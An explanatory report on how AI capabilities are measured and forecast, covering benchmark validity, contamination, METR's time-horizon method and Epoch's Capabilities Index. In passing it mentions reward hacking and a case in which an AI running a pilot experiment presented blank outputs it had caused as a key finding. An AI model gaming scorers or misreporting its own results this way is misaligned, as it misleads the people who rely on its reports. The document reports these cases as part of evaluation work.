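# Measuring What AI Can Do Now, and How Widely It Is Used, Before Forecasting Its Progress

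## What it means to measure AI today, and why forecasts depend on it

Measuring AI progress means establishing what artificial intelligence systems can do at a given date, how much people use them, and what has made them better. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, including computer code. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish test scores when they release a new model. Outside groups run their own checks. They include METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI can do without human help, and Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in the field.

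Tests of AI capability matter for governance as well as forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in a 2025 call for research proposals that one prominent approach to governing AI relies on "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take some step, such as pausing training, if its systems reach a stated level of capability. Such a commitment is only as reliable as the test used to measure that capability. Forecasts depend on the same tests because every forecast starts from a claim about what AI can do now, which is surprisingly hard to establish. Second Thoughts wrote in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that although everyone knows AI is improving, no one knows how quickly.

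### Four questions

People use "how good is AI now?" to ask at least four different questions: what AI can do in a test, what it achieves in real work, how many people and firms use it and how much, and why it has improved. They often use evidence on one of these questions to argue about another.

Models that score highest on tests can still fall short at real work, even when the same people measure both. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score per model. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models that had attempted tasks from Epoch's own daily work. None of the six, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

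Use is a separate matter and has two parts, adoption and intensity. Adoption is whether a person or firm uses AI at all, which the US Census survey of businesses measures. Intensity is how much they use it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, which could happen without any new users if occasional users used it more often. Intensity can also vary widely among users, and a count of adopters doesn't capture that variation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, compared with $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

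More computing power, better methods, or training aimed at the specific skills a chart measures could each explain a rising line on that chart equally well. We need other evidence to determine why AI has improved.

### What a benchmark measures

Researchers usually measure what AI can do now with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, to separate three things that a single score combines. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

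Construct validity is how well a benchmark's task and metric capture the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so the examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle with large numbers, but a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles them, and readers could not tell this from the score alone.

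Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't describe the whole field. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Even with that limitation in the sample, Bean and colleagues' findings make this practice look hard to defend. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged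 three flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers instead of reasoning, which makes its score too high. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination. They add that a popular benchmark can also become less reliable gradually, without any cheating, because developers keep the methods that happen to raise scores on it.

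Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best systems solve nearly all of the problems and the benchmark no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, shows how fast this can happen. When it appeared in late 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, gives a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. A score that high sets a lower bound on the model's ability but provides almost no information about the upper limit. Saturation also breaks the historical record, because the harder benchmark that comes next has its own scale, and its scores can't be joined to the earlier ones.

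### Why a score can be too low and too high at once

Many newer tests measure agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, looks at the error and tries again. The model needs software that gives it access to the tools and manages this loop, and someone has to choose that software, write the instructions and decide how long the agent may run.

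Those choices are part of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and retries that testers use to draw out a system's best performance, and they can change results considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely read index at maximum effort but ties with its rivals one setting lower. Published comparisons don't always test models under the same conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the two models ran at different effort settings, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113.

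When elicitation is weak, a test score is a lower bound on capability. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a clumsy prompt or cut it off too soon. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a case in which the careless tester was itself an AI. They asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. (The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Contamination breaks it, and so does reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.)

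A good benchmark score tends to overstate how useful a model is. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear criterion of success, because otherwise a computer couldn't mark them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin, a severe critic of METR's work, lists ways that METR itself had said its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and very few tasks punish a mistake. METR's researchers also rated the "messiness" of their longer tasks on a scale of 0 to 16. According to Second Thoughts, the average was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

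METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task in its tests as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might be much quicker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

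A single score can understate what a model can do and also overstate how useful it is. These errors do not cancel, because they are about different quantities.

### The three parts of a forecast

Open Philanthropy describes capability tests as more like snapshots of current performance than guides to future development. Forecasting from a snapshot requires a starting level, a growth rate, and an assumption about what causes the growth and whether that cause will last.

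We can calculate how long a quantity will take to reach a target from its current level and its growth rate. If it has to grow by a factor g, it needs log₂(g) doublings, where log₂(g) is the exponent that turns 2 into g. Eightfold growth takes 3 doublings, tenfold growth about 3.3, and thousandfold growth about 10. If each doubling takes d months, the wait is d × log₂(g) months.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), a team at METR, defined an AI model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported, the best model's horizon was 59 minutes and horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. To reach a month of human work, which METR puts at 167 hours, the horizon had to grow by a factor of 167 × 60 / 59, or about 170. That is 7.4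 doublings, which would take 52 months at seven months each, until the middle of 2029. METR's own range ran from late 2028 to early 2031. Infobae also reported a faster rate for 2024 alone, one doubling every three months. At that rate, the same growth would take 22 months, until the start of 2027.

The same formula converts yearly growth into a doubling time by dividing 12 months by log₂ of the yearly growth factor. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months.

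The calculation makes sense only for quantities where "twice as much" means something, such as minutes, dollars, users or arithmetic operations. A rise from 45% to 90% on a benchmark doesn't mean that ability has doubled. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores are only rankings, which can indicate that one model is better than another but not how many times better. If that is right, as it seems to be for most benchmarks, a score can help describe where AI stands but can't measure how fast it is improving.

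An error in the measured level of AI capability shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the rate of progress shifts distant dates more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which at seven months per doubling would move every date in the forecast by about eight months. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the 2029 date by about five months, and a date twice as far away by about ten.

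Uncertainty about the level can also make the growth rate uncertain, because a growth rate comes from comparing levels. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member's personal view, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. Compared with the 59-minute horizon of a year earlier, 12 hours implies a doubling every 3.3 months, and 60 hours a doubling every two months. These rates are rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between. An error that changes all horizons by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that mainly affects the newest models does. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error of the second kind, a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

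Two forecasters may agree on the level and rate of progress but disagree about its causes. The post on tenfold growth expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and argued that the boost would fade once this training used a sizeable share of all computing power. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays another explanation, from METR's inquiry at Anthropic, that most of the recent acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research, in which case growth might reinforce itself. The cause also limits which tasks a trend applies to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, and warned that progress on other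 kinds of task may not have sped up.

Extending a trend line takes minutes, but establishing where AI stands today can take months of expert work. To test one model on existing tasks, METR makes about 1,000 runs, restarts the ones that break, and has several people review those that look like reward hacking, which takes at least one to two weeks. Adding new tasks is far more expensive. By the METR staff member's estimate, having two people time each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and easily cost a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. Studies in which human experts work alongside a model give better evidence than automated tests but take longer, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), and models may improve in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR titled their November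 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The METR staff member expects that by the middle of 2027, if progress keeps its pace, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

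## METR's time horizon: capability measured in human working time

METR's time horizon expresses what an AI agent can do in terms of human working time. Because this is a single scale, running from seconds to weeks, a model from 2019 and one from 2025 fit on the same chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in full.

### From tasks to a curve

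The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources, all scored by a program. METR wrote 66 of them for the suite. Each is a single step that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files alone. One of the longest is to build a payment system that matches transactions across time zones and currencies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that its specification is 3,000 words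 long and that experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to complete the task.

METR then times people doing the same tasks. Its own staff did the very short ones, and outside professionals with about five years' experience on average did most of the rest. On the HCAST tasks, the professionals worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for being quick, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. The paper drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)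 reports that in the larger suite METR adopted later, a task typically had about four human attempts, and an expert's judgement set the length of 29% of the tasks.

The agents get the same instructions and tools as the people and try each task several times, eight in the original paper and six now. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, so half-finished work usually counts as a failure. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, because a model that can do one can often do the others.

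For each model, METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are the two fitted numbers. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside the brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by β.

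### A worked example

Two published points are enough to recover the whole curve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR reported a horizon of about 160 minutes at 50% success and 31 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means four successes per failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The two horizons differ by a factor of 5.16, or 2.37 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 2.37 gives a β of about 0.585.

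We can now predict the model's success on a task of any length. A 16-hour task is six times the 50% horizon, or 2.585 doublings above it. Multiplying by β gives log-odds of −1.51, and σ(−1.51) is about 0.18, so the model should complete roughly 18% of such tasks. A five-minute task is exactly five doublings below the horizon, and the same steps give 95%. The curve therefore predicts that a model with a horizon of more than two and a half hours will still fail one five-minute task in twenty. (Anyone who checks this against METR's code should know that METR (2026) writes the curve with natural logarithms, which makes the same β come out as 0.84.)

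The predictions are less exact than they look. In January 2026, METR listed the model's 50% horizon as 173 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 81 to 411 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month, has a flatter curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives first estimates of its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Its horizon is much longer than the OpenAI model's at 50% but slightly shorter at 80%. These estimates imply a β of 0.41 and a success rate of 33% on 16-hour tasks, nearly twice the OpenAI model's. On five-minute tasks the predicted rate is 91%, which is lower than the OpenAI model's.

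Opus 4.5 may not have been less reliable on short tasks. In a note on the method's limitations that METR (2026) published in January, Kwa explained that the curve has only two numbers to fit, so its top and bottom can't bend separately. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve and lower a model's 80% horizon.

### What the number means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply even odds on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.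 Separate pieces of work don't add up to a longer task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

The method assumes that the time a task takes a human is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. It was a fairly good guide on the original suite, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success across tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold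 increases.

This means that a doubling of the horizon always represents twice the human time but not always the same gain in ability. The flat stretch may also help explain why the estimates for older models are unstable. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting doesn't use release dates, so the formula can't have produced the straight line on METR's chart.

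### The series so far

The seven-month doubling time in the March 2025 paper was 212 days before rounding, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, much shorter than its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, but the 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the rate than in any single horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon but affect the rate less.

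In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to keep the old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since the start of 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which means the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year instead of about 10-fold. This change came from largely the same models. On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizons were shorter and GPT-5's was 55% longer, which steepened the trend. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

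The table shows estimates for five leading models on the newer suite. The first four rows predate METR's statistical correction of March 2026, which shortened recent horizons.

| Model | METR first listed it | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
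| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 5.5 |

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was even less certain. Aigazine reported it as 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The later figure is 17% lower, which is consistent with the March correction. According to Understanding AI, METR researcher David Rein had warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

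In May 2026 METR added the next leading model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR also posted a notice that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's report of 20 November 2026 used new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks that had checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Extrapolating from 59 minutes in March 2025 with the seven-month doubling time would have predicted about seven hours by November 2026. The change of tasks makes the comparison with 27 hours rough, but it can hardly explain a gap that large.

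The new doubling time is about 110 days, longer than January's 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1 and almost identical to the 109 days on the original tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed, because the periods and models differ. The estimates suggest that a forecaster should put the recent doubling time somewhere between three and four months, without relying too heavily on the January figure or reading much into a change of 20 days.

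### Why the upper limit disappears

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5 and an upper limit of 66. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and β is 0.6, close to the value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By the formula, a model should solve about 2.7 of the ten if its horizon is 5 hours, 4.4 if it is 12 hours, and 7.7 if it is 66 hours. The upper limit is thirteen times the lower, but the expected scores differ by only five tasks. A couple of tasks that happened to suit the model, or whose length METR had misjudged, would account for much of that difference.

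Now suppose the model solves all ten. A horizon of 100 hours fits that result better than one of 50 hours, 1,000 hours fits it better still, and the fit keeps improving as h rises, so the data set no upper limit on h. They still set a lower limit, because a model with a short horizon would also have failed many of the easier tasks.

METR's method for calculating the interval has the same problem. METR builds thousands of simulated suites by drawing at random, with repeats, from its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each one. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. When only a handful of real tasks remain unsolved, some simulated suites contain hardly any of them, and the horizons fitted to those suites are much higher.

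METR is least certain about the lengths of its longest tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as one reason why estimates for the newest models had become much noisier than those of 2025. METR (2026) said in a March 2026 note that its results were also becoming more sensitive to the choice of statistical method as models succeeded at more of the tasks in the suite.

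Longer tasks would restore the upper limit, but timing people on them takes many hours. Timing fifty 32-hour tasks twice each would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human timing behind the original paper, even if every attempt succeeded. If only half the attempts succeed, as happened with HCAST and RE-Bench, getting two successful timings per task would take about twice as many attempts. The tasks also wouldn't stay hard for long. With a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, the best models would complete half of the 32-hour tasks within a month. As long as the suite has to stay ahead of the models, the hours needed to time a fixed number of tasks double whenever the horizon does.

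Long tasks also tend to involve decisions that a program can't grade. For its November report, METR added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

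Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. But grades like these have no unit. Nobody can say how many doublings separate "below the bar" from "borderline", so the grades can't be used in the formula that turns a level and a rate into a date. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain hard to establish. Expert grading also takes time from the people best placed to design new tests.

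### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers or put people in serious danger. He argues this partly because the tasks are artificial, which he credits METR with admitting. METR answers that artificial tasks make the horizon longer but don't appear to change how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues found that, for tasks of the same length, each extra point on their 16-point messiness scale lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, the success rate had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023 for both the messier and the tidier tasks.

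This is decent evidence, but only for the range that METR tested. None of its tasks scored above 8 on the scale, and METR rates writing a good research paper higher than that. The trend could be quite different for tasks that score above 8, and the data can't show whether it is.

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on a small set of real software problems from METR's own projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when task length was based on contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on maintainers' times. If the same ratio held for much longer tasks, which nobody has shown, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to between one and a half and five and a half hours of work by someone who knows the project. That would still be a lot of work for an AI to do,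 but much less than three full days of that person's job.

Witkin also complains that METR rests its results on a tiny and biased sample of its peers, and that it has been less open about this. The facts partly support him, since METR had about four attempts per task and most of its testers attended universities in the world's top 100. In a January note that answers criticisms in general and doesn't name Witkin, Kwa concedes that the choice of people and the treatment of their times affect the level of the time horizon. The best engineers would be faster than METR's testers, and using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the task times about 25% longer.

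Kwa defends the growth rate. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would have to be enormous to change the rate much. ErnestScribbler's independent reanalysis supports him, since it barely changed the doubling time. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%.

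This defence has two gaps. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has systematically misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because the long tasks largely determine the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have taken on the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical tester, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and growth would be faster than METR reports. Witkin is right that the sample is weak, but that doesn't support his conclusion that the graph exaggerates progress, because the error could go in either direction.

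*How to game the METR plot*, an essay about the results for 2025, also criticizes the small number of tasks, claiming in a heading that 14 prompts ruled AI discourse that year. It adds that each task's topic is public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Kwa accepts a version of this. He says companies train models on the sort of work that a program can mark, so a suite of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on other work. Avoiding this would require tasks more realistic than the companies' training material, which he calls hard to achieve.

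### Marcus's objections

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's test problems but objects to how METR used them. He questions whether human working time is a good measure of difficulty, and whether a model should count as capable of tasks of a given length when it fails half of them. He also complains that METR's blog and social media posts dropped the paper's qualifications. Readers then stretched a finding about software to cover intellectual work in general.

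METR responds to criticism of the 50% standard by saying that the 80% horizon shows much the same growth. Later figures support that. The best 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025. By early 2026 it was 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is four doublings in little more than a year. Naam is himself a critic, and argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter. METR's reply isn't quite as strong as it looks, because the 50% and 80% horizons are two points on the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements.

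A 99% standard would suit many employers better, and Kwa agrees that some jobs need a success rate above 98% before automating them makes sense. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that this would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, more than Time Horizon 1.1 contains in total. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the method would give every model a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend as the others, but for now that is an extrapolation.

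METR mostly agrees with Marcus on software. Follow-up work that applied the method to other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting images. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. An "AI time horizon" is therefore close to meaningless unless the field is specified, and a forecaster interested in another kind of work needs a starting level for that field, even when using METR's growth rate.

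The method doesn't always work within software, either. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should rise with the hours of work it takes, so models should fail more often on expensive jobs. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

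## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks merged into one score

Whenever METR's tasks become too easy for models, it needs new ones and has to time people on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes much less work to maintain because it reuses existing benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which is designed to track progress for longer than any single benchmark can. A single benchmark can't separate models that find it far too hard or too easy. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better, and the more recent o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. But if enough models take several benchmarks each, the overlaps link the easy tests to the hard ones. The ECI can then place a 2023 model and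 a 2026 model on the same scale, even if they have never taken the same test.

### The equation

Each model m gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs as capability rises past that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, as an example. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same climb takes about 13 points.

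The equation comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The theory normally uses each student's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues used average scores instead, because many AI benchmarks have no published question-by-question results.

The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in the results doesn't come from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

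### Two benchmarks and three models

Suppose models A and B take an easy test and a hard one, and model C takes only the hard one.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | not taken | 88% |

We reverse the equation by converting each score to log-odds, which equal the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty. A score of 12% converts to −2, 50% to 0, 73% to 1 and 88% to 2.

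Let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Then A's capability is 1 and B's is 2. B scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. A's capability is one unit below that difficulty and its log-odds on the hard test are −2, so the hard test's slope is 2. C's log-odds on the hard test are 2, so C's capability is one unit above the difficulty, at 3. We can now predict that C would score σ(3), or 95%, on the easy test, which it never took.

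Choosing 0 and 1 for the easy test was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, because the gaps stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If we fix A and B at those same values, C scores 170. As with degrees Celsius, the zero is a convention, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

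In this example, five scores determine five unknowns exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 253 unknowns, so no solution could match them all, and they looked for values that kept the squared errors small. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. Epoch would not score C, because it requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Models of very different ability can all score close to 0% or 100%, so scores near those limits reveal little about how the models compare.

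### The scores in late 2026

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts more than fifty benchmarks behind the current scores. (Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models.)

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The table gives some scores from Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026.

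| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

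The two fixed models have no interval because Epoch measures every other model's position relative to them. Uncertainty tends to grow with distance from those two. For example, the interval for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, runs from 86 to 103. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, so its score is probably at least as uncertain as Fable 5's, which has a margin of about three points either way. If so, the intervals for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap. Their order is probably more certain than the overlap suggests, because part of the uncertainty is about how far the whole leading group is above GPT-5, and an error in that distance would shift both scores in the same direction.

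Epoch's trend line from September predicted a best score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, six points above the line and about five months ahead of the trend. A single result is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because about one in twenty should score that high by chance.

A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI re-estimates all scores together when new results arrive. In its analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. Leads of a point or two therefore deserve little attention.

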